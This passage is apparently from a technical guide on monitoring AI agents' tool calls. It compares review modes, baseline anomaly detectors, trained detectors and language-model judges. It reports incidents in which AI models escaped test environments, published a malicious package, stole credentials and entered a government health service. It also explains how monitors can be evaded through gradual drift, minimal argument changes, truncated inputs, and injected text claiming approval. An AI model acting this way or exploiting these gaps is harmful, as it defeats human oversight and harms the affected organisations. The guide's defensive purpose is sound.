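Later review also delays no calls. It can run when computers are idle, and it can use a slow model that would hold up every session if it ran live. Reviewers can reduce their work by reading only a sample, but they may then miss rare events. Anthropic's review in July 2026 found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

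The strongest reason to keep old records is that people may only learn later what to look for in them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic staff searched old evaluation transcripts for runs in which Claude had unexpectedly reached the internet. Anthropic carried out this review because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The transcripts from April still recorded Claude's internet access, which a detection rule written at the time might not have flagged.

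### Delays of weeks and months

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for between 12 and 16 weeks, and for nearly all of that time nobody was looking.

The harm had happened much faster. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. An alert within a few minutes might have prevented some of this. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

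The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions either, so an operator can't count on victims to report them.

The organisation affected by a case in Australia took about as long to learn of it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions when it found a way into the Medicare statistics service, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files, according to the company's statement as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

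Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare statistics service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of "billions" of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia | 83 |
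| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of that inbox | 84 |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay in notifying the government and wanted the investigation to examine why the agency's own systems had not detected the access.

For Services Australia, 30 days of the delay, more than a third, came after OpenAI had documented the incident. A faster detector would not have shortened that part. An alert needs a named recipient who can act on it and a deadline for sending it.

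The first report from a later review can also be wrong. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But the statement IT-Online quotes from later that month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

The retailer plans to delete full arguments after 30 days, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare access, and Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find its earliest incident. After delays that long, only the retailer's short entries would remain, so they should include the tool, table, row limit and destination of every export.

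If the retailer waits for another company's scandal to prompt a review, a call could go unexamined indefinitely. A fixed schedule would prevent most of that delay. If the retailer reviews each day's records overnight, it will examine a call within about a day. That is far too late to stop the export, but early enough to change a stolen password before someone uses it again.

Anthropic has since combined all three modes for its own evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now uses a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also expanded its later review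 of other internal agents. It gives no error rates for the classifier, so we can't yet tell how well this works.

### Matching each tool to a mode

An operator can choose a mode for each tool by asking whether anyone can undo a call's effect, how quickly the effect becomes permanent, and how many calls the check would have to cover. If an effect becomes permanent before the live pipeline can respond, the gateway should hold the call for a check before it runs. If there is more time, or if harm builds up over many calls, live detection is usually enough. Every tool should get later review, because the other two modes will miss some things.

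Whether an automated rule or a person should check a tool's calls depends mainly on how many there are. A rule that takes milliseconds can check thousands of refunds, too many for a person to review. In the table below, people review large refunds, exports, mass emails and deletions. These total 68 calls a day, which take a little over two hours at two minutes each. If more of a tool's calls need review than people have time to check, the operator should narrow the rule that sends them for review, for example by approving a regular report to a known recipient in advance.

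Calls that limit harm, such as revoking a stolen password, should never wait for a person.

The call volumes below are invented and add up to the retailer's 20,000 calls a day.

| Tool | Can the retailer undo the effect? | Time to harm | Calls a day | Main mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one order | No, but one look-up discloses little | Minutes, over many calls | 17,000 | Live detection of unusual totals |
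| Change one address | Yes, until a parcel leaves | Hours | 1,600 | Live detection |
| Refund up to $50 | Sometimes | Minutes, over many calls | 1,330 | Automatic rule before execution, with live detection of repeats |
| Refund more than $50 | Seldom | Less than a second | 60 | Person approves before execution |
| Delete old order files | Only from a backup | Less than a second | 5 | Person approves before execution |
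| Email many customers | No | A few seconds | 2 | Person approves before execution |
| Export a customer table | No | 5 seconds | 1 | Automatic rule, then a person, before execution |
| Revoke a password or cancel an export | Usually | Waiting does the harm | 2 | No hold, with an immediate alert to a person |

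## Detecting unusual tool use from counts, first uses and order

A single order look-up, address change or small refund does little harm, so the retailer's live detector has to detect when a series of them differs from a baseline of the agent's normal tool use. The simplest detectors compare how many calls the agent makes, which ones are new and what order they come in with that baseline, and can score a call in far less than a millisecond.

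### Building a baseline

Normal behavior depends on the software. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built a separate baseline for each program they monitored, and expected it to be specific to the program's version, configuration and site. For AI agents, normal behavior also depends on the model. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, fitted a monitor to healthy runs of one model. When used on another model doing the same tasks with the same tools, the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failed run above a random healthy one, was 0.527, little better than guessing. Refitting the monitor to the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. Dubey studied failures such as loops, not misuse, but a misuse detector that relies on a baseline has the same problem.

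The type of task matters too. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks and marked a run as a violation if, for example, the agent read sensitive data and then sent something outside. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, but only 4 of 90 system-administration runs did. If a baseline pooled the two types, an outgoing email would look fairly normal for an agent repairing a server.

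The retailer should therefore keep a baseline for each combination of agent release, model version and task type. The software that starts the session should set the task type, because otherwise an agent following a hidden instruction could label its session "reporting" to make an export look normal.

The amount of history needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. Forrest and colleagues found that one mail program produced almost no new patterns after about 3,000 system calls. Dhodapkar and Pishori consider roughly 200 runs enough for a coarse model, because their model predicted the next risk level correctly 65.6% of the time with 35 runs of history, 72.3% with 178 and about 74% with 357. The retailer has 200 sessions in about five hours, but five hours on a Monday morning are a poor guide to Saturday night. Four weeks would cover each day of the week four times and give 560,000 calls,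 though only 28 of them would be exports.

### Keeping past misuse out

If misuse during those four weeks made exports ten times as common, later exports would look a tenth as unusual. One way to avoid this is to generate the history artificially. Forrest and colleagues used 112 invented email messages, and Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both artificially and from live use. Scripted tasks contain no attacks, but they leave out most of the unusual requests that real customers make.

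Live records cover those requests, but nobody can be sure they are clean. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, so waiting a month before using the records would not have removed it. The retailer can limit the damage in three ways:

- It can count a pattern as normal only after it has appeared in, say, five sessions for different customers. One session that repeats a call 1,000 times then cannot establish a pattern.
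- An analyst can read through the rarest patterns before approving the baseline. With eight tools there are only 64 possible pairs of consecutive tools, so this takes minutes.
- It can store the counts by session. If someone later discovers misuse, the retailer can subtract that session and score the later records again.

Removing every strange session would go too far, because the detector would then raise an alarm whenever a legitimate customer made a strange request.

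### First uses, rates, refusals and overdue calls

The easiest signal to compute is the first use of a tool or target. The detector looks up how often this agent has used the tool with this target on this type of task, and flags the call if the count is zero. The operator has to define "target" carefully. Almost every order number is new, so treating order numbers as targets would flag most look-ups. For exports, the table and the destination account make good targets. If the agent had never sent data to storage account 7731, the retailer's detector could flag the export as soon as its attempt record arrived.

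The baseline also gives an estimate of how many such flags to expect. The chance that the next call uses a new combination of tool and target is roughly the number of combinations seen exactly once, divided by the total number of calls. If 56 combinations appeared exactly once in the 560,000 calls, about 1 call in 10,000 will use a new combination, or two a day.

The second signal is an unusually high call rate. If calls arrive independently at an average of λ per period, the number in one period follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of k or more is:

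```
P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + ... + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)
```

The retailer's agent makes 1,330 small refunds a day, an average of 0.92 a minute. The probability of six or more in any given minute is about 0.04%. A day has 1,440 minutes, so this would still happen by chance about once every two days.

The result depends heavily on λ. If refunds average three a minute at lunchtime, the probability of six or more in a minute is 8%, and a detector that used the daily average would raise false alarms throughout lunch. The operator should estimate λ separately for each hour and weekday. The independence assumption can also fail, since one delayed delivery van can prompt dozens of refund requests. The operator can check it by comparing the variance of the counts with their mean, which are equal in a Poisson distribution. If the variance is several times larger, the operator should use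 the highest counts in the baseline instead of the formula.

CloudTrail, the audit log for Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a feature that compares calls and errors per minute with their average over roughly the preceding seven days, according to AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console*. It displays the change as a percentage, which can be misleading because a rise from 1 call a minute to 3 and a rise from 100 to 300 both appear as 300%. If calls follow a Poisson distribution, three or more occur in 8% of minutes when the average is 1, but 300 practically never occur in a minute when the average is 100.

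The same formula works for refusals. If the policy normally refuses one call in 200, a 20-call session has 0.1 refusals on average, and the probability of three or more is about 1 in 6,500. The detector should count a refused operation and its retries as one refusal, and leave out refusals for exceeding a rate limit.

Microsoft uses similar signals in Entra ID Protection, a service that monitors how agents sign in to company systems. It flags an agent that accesses unfamiliar resources, signs in more often than usual or tries to reach something it has no permission for. All of its detections for agents are currently offline, meaning they don't run in real time, so an operator who needs to stop a call within seconds has to build equivalent checks on the attempt log.

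The fourth signal is the number of a session's unmatched attempts that have passed their tool's deadline. If one call in 1,000 is normally overdue, a 20-call session averages 0.02 overdue attempts, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 5,000. This assumes that calls are independent, and here, too, they often aren't. When the payment service slows down, hundreds of sessions will have overdue refunds at once, and the retailer should check the service first. The agent is a more likely cause when only one session has them.

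A completion-only log supports these signals poorly:

| Signal | What a completion-only log allows |
|---|---|
| First use of a tool or target | An alarm after the call has finished, and none if the policy refuses the call or the call never ends |
| Unusual call rate | A late count that leaves out refused and unfinished calls |
| Burst of refusals | Nothing, if the log omits refused calls |
| Attempts past their deadline | Nothing, because the log doesn't show that the calls began |

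### From system calls to the order of tool calls

The order of calls can be unusual even when their counts look normal. Forrest and colleagues developed an influential way to detect unusual order. They recorded the system calls of `sendmail`, a mail program, and listed which calls followed which within a short sliding window. They then checked new activity for pairs missing from this baseline.

The method carries over directly to tool calls. Suppose the whole baseline is one session, and the detector looks two calls ahead:

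```
baseline:     find_customer, look_up_order, refund, send_message
new session:  find_customer, look_up_order, export_table, send_message
```

The new session has five pairs to check, three of neighbouring calls and two of calls two places apart. Three of the five are missing from the baseline, which gives a mismatch rate of 60%. In the baseline, `export_table` never followed `find_customer` or `look_up_order` and never came before `send_message`.

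Real attacks produced much lower rates. With the longest window, four kinds of successful attack on `sendmail` and a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. Two failed attacks also produced mismatches, at rates of 0.6% and 2.7%. Normal `sendmail` activity had none because Forrest and colleagues had kept adding normal patterns to the baseline until the mismatches stopped. They didn't measure false alarms on a mail server in everyday use.

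The method relies on a program's code being fixed, so that its system calls occur in much the same order each time. An agent's model chooses each step as it runs, so the order can vary. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent may consult either the orthopaedics tool or the psychiatry tool first, and both orders are fine. The system therefore learns which tools can be used in either order. Another solution is to estimate each step's probability, instead of only checking whether the step has occurred before. Forrest and colleagues suggested this as future work, using a Markov chain.

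### The surprise score

A first-order Markov model predicts the next tool from the current one alone. To build it, the operator counts how often tool b came directly after tool a, and divides by the number of times any tool came after a:

```
p(b | a) = N(a → b) / N(a)
surprise = −log2 p(b | a)
```

The surprise score is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the step was half as likely. Suppose the retailer's baseline contains 10,000 customer look-ups:

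| Next call after a customer look-up | Count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | 7,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 bits |
| Address change | 2,000 | 0.2 | 2.3 bits |
| Refund | 990 | 0.099 | 3.3 bits |
| Table export | 10 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

A typical step after a customer look-up scores 1.2 bits on average, so the export stands out clearly.

Now suppose an analyst finds that all ten exports belonged to a separate reporting task and moves them to that task's baseline. The customer-service baseline then has 9,990 customer look-ups and no exports after them. The estimated probability is zero and the surprise is infinite, which would be absurd if the baseline had only 20 look-ups. Smoothing solves this by adding a small number α to every count, where V is the number of possible next tools:

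```
p(b | a) = (N(a → b) + α) / (N(a) + α × V)
```

With α = 1 and eight tools, the export has a probability of 1/9,998, or 13.3 bits. With only 100 look-ups in the baseline, its probability would be 1/108, or 6.8 bits. The score is lower because 100 look-ups are weaker evidence that exports don't normally happen. Lowering α to 0.01 would raise the score from 13.3 to 19.9 bits without any new evidence, so the operator should choose α by checking which value best predicts sessions outside the baseline. V should also include one entry for "any other tool", so that a newly added tool gets a finite score.

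Rare steps have uncertain scores even when the baseline contains them. If a step occurred once in 1,000 opportunities, its true surprise could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5 to 15 bits. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agents' recorded runs and calculates these ranges using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Adding α to each count before calculating the probabilities gives the average of that distribution.

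### How well Markov models describe agents

A first-order model predicts each call only from the one before it. It can miss an agent that reads a customer file, writes a summary and emails it to a stranger, because each pair of neighbouring steps may be common. A second-order model uses the last two calls, but it needs more history because it has more probabilities to estimate. The number rises from 64 to 512 with eight tools, and from 10,000 to a million with 100 tools.

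Dhodapkar and Pishori partly avoid this problem by tracking a running risk level instead of the last tool. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. A second-order model predicted the next level with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for a first-order model, but both detected 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

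Those results may be due more to the task types than to the Markov chain. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). The labels are also crude. An email sent after the agent had read sensitive data could count as a violation even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts. Still, the running risk level is a good idea for the retailer because it lets a simple model account for the agent having read the customer table an hour ago.

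*ChainWatch* (2026) proposes a richer model that assigns each call to a stage of an attack and also uses call rates and the time between calls. It is a design specification, so its accuracy is still unknown.

### Scoring a session that hasn't ended

A live detector has to judge a trajectory before it is complete. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) states formally that whether a run has gone wrong by step k depends partly on later steps, so a monitor at step k can only estimate the risk. *PrefixGuard* (2026) illustrates this with two runs that begin identically and then reach different outcomes. No detector could tell them apart during the shared part.

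*HINTBench* (2026) measured how much worse language models are at detecting unsafe runs when they judge early. It cut unsafe runs off just after the first risky action, so they already contained the evidence. The best model scored only 64.43 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 80.34 on complete runs. It tended to call the unfinished runs safe.

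*CatchBench* (2026) tests detectors after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a run's steps. These percentages are useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use them live because nobody knows how long a session will be until it ends. The retailer should compare a session's score after five calls with the scores of baseline sessions at the same point. It also shouldn't treat a missing step, such as a confirmation message after a refund, as suspicious until the agent has had time to take it.

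Live scoring also has to use the order in which attempts arrive. A log of only completed calls lists them in the order they finish and can leave some out. If the agent looks up a purchase, requests a bulk change that the policy blocks, and then issues a refund, such a log shows only the look-up and the refund, which is an ordinary sequence. When one reply from the model contains several parallel calls, their order means little, so the detector should score each against the last call of the previous reply.

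The operator must also decide how many recent calls to score together. A short window reacts quickly to a single unusual call. If an export scores 10 bits and the calls before it average 1.2, the average over the last two calls is 5.6 bits, but over the last ten it is only 2.1. A long window is better at finding a run of mildly unusual calls. A 3-bit call has a one in eight chance of happening, but eight of them in a row are rare. However, if the agent makes a call every 5 seconds, a ten-call window takes 45 seconds to fill.

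A running total called CUSUM, which Dubey uses, avoids having to choose a fixed window:

```
S_new = max(0, S_old + surprise − allowance)
```

With an allowance of 2 bits per call, ordinary calls keep the total near zero. One export at 10 bits raises it to 8 immediately, and eight calls in a row at 3 bits raise it to 8 by adding 1 bit each.

Accumulating evidence helps more when the trouble lasts. Dubey compared a monitor that has a memory with one that judges each step almost in isolation. The monitor with a memory detected 9 percentage points more failures when a run ended within three steps of going wrong, and 40 points more when it continued for at least nine. In a collection of 771 failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and neither monitor detected any of those. For the retailer, a first-use rule on exports is more useful than a running total,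 because a single export is enough to leak the table.

### What these detectors get wrong

Legitimate new work looks unusual at first, which can cause false alarms. A product recall can multiply refunds overnight, and a new loyalty scheme brings tools and targets that aren't in the baseline. The retailer can reduce these false alarms by having its staff register planned changes in advance.

A new model or tool version needs a new baseline. Before release, the operator can run the new version on recorded tasks in a copy of the system and compare its transition probabilities with the old ones. The operator can also start the new baseline from the old counts divided by 100, so that the new version's sessions soon outweigh them.

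Updating the baseline automatically is convenient but risky. If the baseline is the average of the last seven days, an attacker who increases the number of refunds by 1% a day always stays within about 4% of it, yet doubles the number in ten weeks. The operator should also keep an older, approved baseline and compare the current one with it every month. Forrest and colleagues did not allow for normal behaviour changing over time.

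Slow misuse can also stay within normal rates from the start. Five extra $40 refunds a day cost the retailer $73,000 a year. But the daily number of small refunds varies by about 36 in either direction by chance, so five more wouldn't stand out in the total, and neither would a month's worth. A count of refunds per bank account would make them obvious if they all went to one account, but not if they went to hundreds. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

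The most serious weakness is that a call can be normal in its tool, timing and position in the session, and harmful only in its content or purpose. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) gave trained detectors little more than the tools' names, a fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the responses. Their AUROC was about 0.64 on tasks they hadn't seen, and it rose above 0.89 when they could also use the text of the arguments and responses. The detector without that text appeared to reach 0.90 when the same tasks occurred in both training and testing, so an operator who tests a baseline only on familiar tasks will probably overestimate how well it works.

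The opposite error, flagging acceptable behaviour, is at least as common, because unusual behaviour is often harmless or even good. In Forrest and colleagues' tests, a harmless mail-forwarding loop had a mismatch rate of 2.3%, well above the 0.3% of one successful attack. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, classified the steps in 347 runs of a working agent as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. The agent verified its work directly after only 2.1% of executing steps, so a check at that point would have scored 5.6 bits of surprise. The agent succeeded at all 20 tasks in which it made such a check.

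The anomaly rules in Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring product, don't raise alerts, because an anomaly isn't necessarily malicious or even suspicious. They write their findings to a table that analysts can use in investigations and in other detection rules. Likewise, a high surprise score shouldn't by itself be grounds to treat a session as malicious, but it is a good reason to examine the session more closely, for instance with a slower trained detector or a language-model judge.

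## Trained detectors and language-model judges

A detector that sees only tool names and counts can't tell a $40 refund that a customer requested from one caused by a hidden instruction. It also has to read the call's arguments, its result and the task the agent was given. A trained detector learns from recorded runs what misuse or normal work looks like. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions and a record of the agent's actions, and decides whether those actions are acceptable.

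Four studies examine trained detectors. TraceAegis (Liu and colleagues, October 2025) learns an agent's usual workflow and finds departures from it. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network to find runs that don't fit their task. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find the step where a run went wrong. Zavrak (May 2026) measures how much the text of tool calls improves a detector.

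| | TraceAegis | Trajectory Guard | TrajAD | Zavrak's detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Order, arguments and results of tool calls | Task and the agent's steps | Task, reasoning, actions and results | Arguments and results of tool calls |
| Training data | Normal runs | 5,752 normal runs | About 57,000 runs, half of them faulty | Labelled sessions from 70% of the tasks |
| Main test | 600 runs for each of two agents, half abnormal | 1,000 normal and 836 faulty runs | About 6,300 runs, half of them faulty | Sessions from another 20% of the tasks |
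| When it scores | After the run | On a whole run or plan | At fixed intervals during the run | After the session |
| Running time | Not reported | 32 ms on a graphics card, 161 ms on a processor | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the four was tested on single calls before they ran.

### Learning a workflow from gateway logs

TraceAegis needs only records that a gateway can make. It sorts tools into levels by where they appear in normal runs, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each run into short chains. If the retailer's agent looks up an order, issues a refund and changes an address, the chains might be "look-up, refund" and "look-up, address change". A language model writes a rule that summarises the arguments and results in similar chains, for example that refunds follow reports of damaged or missing parcels.

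A new run is suspicious if it contains an unfamiliar chain. If all its chains are familiar, a language model checks whether their contents match the learned rules.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents for a clinic and a purchasing department. Half of the abnormal runs used unfamiliar sequences. The others used familiar sequences that made no sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the clinic results were as follows (the 23 false alarms follow from the reported precision and accuracy):

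| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 abnormal runs | 291 | 9 |
| 300 normal runs | 23 | 277 |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that are really abnormal. Recall is the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

```
precision = 291 / (291 + 23) = 0.927
recall    = 291 / (291 + 9)  = 0.970
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.948
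```

Precision and F1 depend on how common abnormal runs are in the test. Precision would be much lower at the retailer, where misuse is rare. F1 can also make a useless detector look good. In Zavrak's main dataset, 86% of sessions are attacks, so a detector that flagged every session would have an F1 of 0.93.

The learned rules helped most with familiar sequences. In the purchasing test, GPT-OSS-120B found only 13 of 150 such runs without the rules and 130 with them. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, found 64 with the rules, so an operator who wants to save money by using a smaller model should test it first.

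TraceAegis also flagged 132 of 140 runs in which a technology company's testers had planted faults in the order of calls. In one run, instructions hidden in a configuration file made an agent write its report before running the check that the report depended on. This is useful evidence from a production system, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the company's normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

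### Comparing a run with its task

Advani describes Trajectory Guard as a recurrent autoencoder, although Zavrak lists it as rule-based. The autoencoder is a neural network that reads a run step by step, compresses it into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. It learns only from normal runs, so it tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. Another part of the network turns the task description into 128 numbers, and training moves these closer to the numbers for the matching run. An orderly run that belongs to a different task should therefore stand out too. In a test of each part, reconstruction alone gave an F1 of 0.75, comparison with the task gave 0.82, and both together gave 0.92.

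Advani made the faulty runs by having GPT-5 insert one to three steps that didn't belong, such as a search for new apps while the agent was changing a phone contract. F1 was 0.88 on runs from one source and 0.94 on runs from another.

The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. But neither test included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. RAS-Eval also contains normal sessions, which Zavrak used, so Advani could have measured false alarms on it.

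Trajectory Guard is fast enough to score a session again after every call. Even on an ordinary processor, the retailer's 20,000 daily calls would take only 54 minutes of computing. Session length is a bigger concern, because the retailer's sessions average 20 calls and F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. The score fell because the 128 numbers used to represent a run can't hold all the details of a long one.

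### Finding the faulty step

TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, that reports whether a run is faulty and where the first fault occurred. Training it required thousands of faulty runs with the fault marked, which the researchers made in four steps:

1. They took a run that had completed its task correctly.
2. They changed one step, for example by giving a tool the wrong argument, adding a pointless loop, or having the agent continue after the task was finished.
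3. A language model wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had continued from there.
4. Software labelled the changed step as the fault.

This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. In a check of 500 samples, human reviewers agreed with the marked position 94.5% of the time.

TrajAD's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, was 0.818, compared with 0.704 for the same model without the training. Training improved fault location much more, raising the rate at which the model identified the exact faulty step from 5.5% to 53.8%. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues left one of five types of task out of the training data, TrajAD detected faults in that type about as well as before, but located only 38.3% of them.

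When TrajAD finds a fault, the harness can stop the agent before its next step, return to the point before the fault and try again. This keeps the mistake from affecting later steps, but the faulty step has already run. TrajAD could therefore stop the retailer's export only by flagging an earlier step in the session.

The test runs also included everything that happened after the fault, which a live detector wouldn't have. The faults were mostly mistakes, such as loops and wrong arguments, which an agent that steals data efficiently may not make.

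### What the text of a call adds

Zavrak's main dataset also came from RAS-Eval. It contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing calendars, files and databases. In the attacks, an adversary changed a tool's arguments, falsified its results, or did both.

Zavrak converted the arguments and result of each call into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The simpler detectors used the average and maximum of each number across a session. The more complex ones used a graph showing which calls followed each other and which results reappeared in later arguments.

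The graph added little. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 using only the averages and maxima, while the best graph network reached 0.917. XGBoost found 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. (Its F1 of 0.958 shouldn't be compared with the graph networks' scores of 0.73 to 0.77. From the reported error rates, the first appears to cover only attacks, while the others average both classes.)

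The text made such a difference partly because these attacks usually changed the contents of calls but not the choice of tools. It would matter less for detecting a sudden export, which stands out by its tool name.

The detectors were also much weaker when an attack changed very little text. In one test, a graph network found 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed arguments alone. If an attacker replaces one account number in a refund, the embedding may hardly change. A rule that compares the account number with the one on the order would work better for the retailer. Zavrak's detectors also read only the first 512 characters of each text, so they would miss a dangerous command at the end of a long script.

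### How the test changes the score

The gain from reading the text also depends on whether the detector has seen the test tasks before. The scores below are AUROC for one of Zavrak's graph networks:

| What the detector used | Some tasks in both training and testing | Only new tasks in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a fingerprint of the arguments and response length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

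Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn to recognise a task instead of an attack, and its score then falls on new tasks.

New tasks don't always cause this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used AgentDrift, a benchmark in which all tasks of one type share the same tools. A detector that only counted tools had an AUROC of 0.777 on the standard test and 0.788 on new tasks. When they hid all tool names from a detector that read the order of calls, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. New tools therefore seem to matter more than new tasks. When they randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the AUROC fell only to 0.794.

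Zavrak's results have two other weaknesses. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could have learned that model's writing style. Detection was also much worse on ATBench, a collection of short sessions with subtler attacks. The best detector there found 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of normal sessions. At the retailer, that false alarm rate would produce about 210 false alarms a day.

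### What a language-model judge receives

A language-model judge can compare an action with the user's request without having seen similar attacks. If a customer asks where a parcel is and the agent tries to export the customer table, a capable model should be able to tell that the export doesn't match the request.

How well this works depends on what the judge receives:

- *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a judge that receives only the current action. The judge, a small model called GPT-5 Nano, gives the action a suspicion score from 0 to 1. By default, a tool call that scores 0.5 or more doesn't run.
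- Meta's AlignmentCheck receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but not the tools' results.
- The judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user, receives the user's messages and the tool calls. According to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it doesn't receive tool results.
- OpenAI's judge for its internal coding agents also analyses the agents' internal reasoning, as IT Brief UK reports. It reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, which is too late to stop a 90-second export.

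A judge that receives only the current action can't detect that a small export is the 500th in a row. Giving the judge more context solves this but exposes it to more text that an attacker may have written. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to export a table and a claim that the security team has approved the export. If the judge's context includes that page, the judge may also treat the export as approved.

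Withholding tool results from the judge blocks the most direct route for such an attack, but an agent can still copy an attacker's words into a tool's arguments. At the retailer, the user's messages come from customers, so an attacker can also write to the judge directly. The judge's instructions should state that nothing a customer writes can authorise an export.

### Cost, delay and errors of judges

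Advani measured delays of 557 to 735 milliseconds for three judges that ran on their providers' servers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports about 4 seconds for a judge and 1.19 milliseconds for a small trained detector. If the retailer replaced the 0.3-second scoring step in its live pipeline with a 4-second judge, the detection delay would rise from 2 to 5.7 seconds, and the export would start sending data before the alert.

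Judges also need more compute to read longer records. A judge that rereads the whole session after each of 20 calls processes 210 calls' worth of text (1 + 2 + ... + 20), compared with 20 if it reads only the newest call. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) explores using trace rules alongside the judge to reduce this compute.

Claude Code's auto mode saves time by using two stages. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that the first stage produces a single token, a word or piece of a word, and tends to block too much. Only flagged actions go to a second stage, which reasons about them at more length. gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's test results:

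| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but also let through some harmful actions that the first had caught. That is probably worthwhile for a programmer who would otherwise be interrupted constantly, but the retailer could reasonably use the stricter first stage alone for its one export a day. Because the second test included only 52 real actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

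Anthropic doesn't run the judge on calls to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. This is sensible for a programmer's own files, but the retailer would have to leave its export off such a list, even though the export only reads data.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. But some users approve commands they don't understand, so manual review may be a fairly low standard. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that auto mode's judge may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear, and recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

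### Whether the results carry over to real agents

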